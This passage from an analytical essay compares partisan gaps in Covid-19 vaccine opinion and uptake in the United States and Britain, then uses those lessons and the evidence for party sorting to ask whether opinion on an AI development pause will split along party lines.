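| March 2020 | Approve of cancelling large gatherings | 89% | 84% | 5 points |
| February 2021 | Had a dose or planned to | 83% | 56% | 27 points |
| September 2021 | Had at least one dose | 90% | 58% | 32 points |
| September 2023 | Planned to get the new vaccine | 70% | 24% | 46 points |

These are four different questions, so the table doesn't measure a steady trend. It does show how long a wide gap between the parties can exist while most supporters of both are on the same side. In 2021 most Republicans took the vaccine, though they were far less likely than Democrats to do so. Most supporters of the two parties were on opposite sides only on the 2023 question, which was about another dose after the emergency had passed.

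Donald Trump supported the vaccines, and his administration paid to speed up their development, so the simplest version of the leader explanation does not fit. In 2020, prominent Democrats suggested that Trump might sacrifice safety to announce a vaccine before the election, according to *The role of non–COVID-specific and COVID-specific factors in predicting a shift*. YouGov found that the gap between the parties' voters was already wide that summer, narrowed in September and October, and was wide again once vaccination had begun. This fits the idea that the Democrats' warnings temporarily made their own voters more cautious.

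Trump did not publicise his own vaccination in January 2021. He endorsed the vaccine on Fox News in March, but nearly half of Republicans still said in April that they would decline it, according to *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*. By then he had lost the presidency and much of his audience. Meanwhile, other Republican leaders often played down the disease and spread false claims about the vaccine, according to *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*.

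The change of president may have mattered as much as anything politicians said. *Politics in Public Health* found that in the month after Joe Biden took office, more people moved from refusing the vaccine to accepting it in states that had voted for him than in states that had voted for Trump. Differences in distrust of the government and of the vaccines accounted for about 80% of the variation between states. Vaccination rates then diverged. KERO's *Political gap in vaccine distribution continues to grow, study shows* reports that the gap between counties that voted for Biden and counties that voted for Trump grew from 2 percentage points to nearly 12 by 6 July 2021, when the rates were 47% and 35%.

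Baxter-King and colleagues tested vaccination messages in ten experiments with 85,191 Americans. In October 2020, an endorsement from Trump made Republicans more willing to take a vaccine and Democrats less willing. In April 2021, endorsements from Barack Obama and Biden made unvaccinated people in both parties less willing. Factual information about the vaccines either had little effect or moved Republicans and Democrats by similar amounts. A campaign for an AI pause might therefore divide voters less if it relied on evidence about AI systems instead of endorsements from politicians. But these experiments were about a personal health decision, and people may respond differently to arguments about a law.

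### The same disease in Britain

In Britain, Boris Johnson's Conservative government ran the Covid-19 vaccination campaign and Labour supported it. In January 2021, as the vaccines were becoming available, Gravelle, Phillips and colleagues asked 4,612 Americans and 4,550 Britons the same questions about vaccines in general (*Estimating the size of “anti-vax” and vaccine hesitant populations*, 2022). They sorted respondents into groups by latent class analysis. The table merges the two supportive groups into one and the two sceptical groups into another, and leaves out people who strongly agreed with every statement, including contradictory ones.

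| Supporters of | Supportive of vaccines | Hesitant or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats (US) | 73% | 18% |
| Republicans (US) | 53% | 38% |
| Labour (UK) | 80% | 11% |
| Conservatives (UK) | 80% | 8% |
| Brexit Party or UKIP (UK) | 57% | 25% |

Support for vaccines was 20 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats, but the same among Labour and Conservative supporters. On Britain's populist right, supporters of the Brexit Party, which later became Reform UK, and of UKIP, Nigel Farage's former party, had views on vaccines closer to those of Republicans than of Conservatives. Agreement between Labour and the Conservatives seems to have done less to reassure people who had rejected both parties. The same could happen with AI, since Reform now has more support than either.

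The difference between the countries also appeared in who got vaccinated. Klymak and Vlandas (2022), in *Partisanship and Covid-19 vaccination in the UK*, compared vaccination rates in English constituencies in October 2021. Where the Conservative share of the vote was 10 points higher, the share of people with a second dose was about 3 points higher. Most of that difference arose because Conservatives tend to live in older and better-off places. It fell to under 1 point when Klymak and Vlandas controlled for such traits.

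A YouGov survey of individuals gave a similar result. After adjusting for age, class, region and other traits, the odds of being vaccinated were about 1.4 times as high for Conservative voters as for other people. With 92% of the sample vaccinated, this is a difference of about 2 percentage points. The gap in the United States was 32 points in the opposite direction. The American figure is not adjusted for age or income, but these would need to have very large effects to explain the difference between the two countries.

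Conservative voters in Britain were less likely than others to wear masks or avoid crowded places, so they were not simply more worried about Covid-19. People who had voted to leave the European Union were less likely to be vaccinated. In December 2020, before most people could get a vaccine, the odds that right-wing Britons would refuse one were about twice those of people in the political centre, according to *Vaccine Confidence and Hesitancy at the Start of COVID-19 Vaccine Deployment*. Britain had some of the values that might have turned the right against vaccines, but they did not produce a gap between the main parties like the American one.

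So the technology alone did not determine the size or direction of the gap. The comparison cannot isolate party leaders' messages, however, because much else differed:

- The Conservatives governed Britain throughout the vaccination campaign, while the Republicans lost the presidency weeks after the American one began. Conservative voters may have trusted their own government as much as they followed its advice.
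- Britain has a national health service that offered the vaccine everywhere. Access to healthcare varies more in the United States, and many Republican states are rural.
- Britain relied heavily on the AstraZeneca vaccine, which American regulators never authorised.

For AI, the first difference is the most important, because voters seem to worry less about it when their own party governs.

### Signs of sorting in opinion on AI

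Sorting happens when people's opinions on an issue come to match their party's. If leaders drive it, as in Zaller's model, they should take opposite sides before their voters do, their most attentive supporters should move first, and the gap between the parties' supporters should be wider among people who know more about politics. In American opinion on climate change, the first and third signs are fairly clear. The evidence for the second is less direct, because Krosnick and colleagues found the movement among strong partisans, who are not always the most attentive.

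| Sign | Evidence on AI in the United States by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leaders take opposite sides before voters | Partly present. Trump opposes a slowdown and Democrats are divided, but some gaps between voters are older than his statement |
| The most attentive supporters move first | Not measured in the main polls on a pause |
| The gap widens with political knowledge | Not measured in the main polls on a pause |

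A partisan gap in opinion on the pace of AI development had opened before Trump rejected a slowdown, which does not fit a simple account of voters following their leaders. Voters might instead have responded to his administration's earlier promotion of AI. Researchers could check this as Merkley and Stecula did for climate change, by recording how often each party's politicians appear in news about AI and what they say, then seeing whether opinion moves afterwards.

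The closest available substitute for the second sign is a comparison between Republicans in Trump's MAGA movement and other Republicans. In May 2026, MAGA supporters were less likely than other Trump voters to put AI safety ahead of beating China, so the people most attached to Trump were closer to his position. But attachment to a leader is different from following politics, and these voters may have held the same views before he expressed his. To show who moved first, researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly and group them by their interest in politics.

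A single large poll could test the third sign if it included a few factual questions about politics. The partisan gap among people who did well on those questions could then be compared with the gap among people who did badly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two gaps, the poll would need more than 3,100 Democrats and Republicans before weighting. POLITICO's September poll would have been too small even if it had included the questions.

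The questions should be about politics, not AI. People who read a lot about AI will have seen warnings from researchers and company executives that aren't tied to a party. If the gap between Democrats and Republicans is wider among people who know a lot about AI, that could mean the two groups weigh the same warnings differently, whatever their leaders say.

The size of today's partisan gap on an AI pause is a poor guide to how divided the parties will become. In 2001 the parties were 20 points apart on the cause of global warming, although a majority of each held the same view, and the gap later grew. Today's gap on an AI pause is slightly narrower, but it may not grow in the same way. A similar gap on building nuclear plants has hardly changed since 2020.

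If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, a well-known Democrat, or an ally such as Bernie Sanders, could harden Republican opinion on AI just by becoming the main voice for a pause, even if Trump says nothing more about the subject. Merkley and Stecula see a trade-off for campaigners, because an issue that gains politicians' attention also tends to become a party dispute. AI is still a low priority for most voters, so supporters of a pause need more people to care about it. But the politicians best able to make that happen could also drive away the other party's voters.
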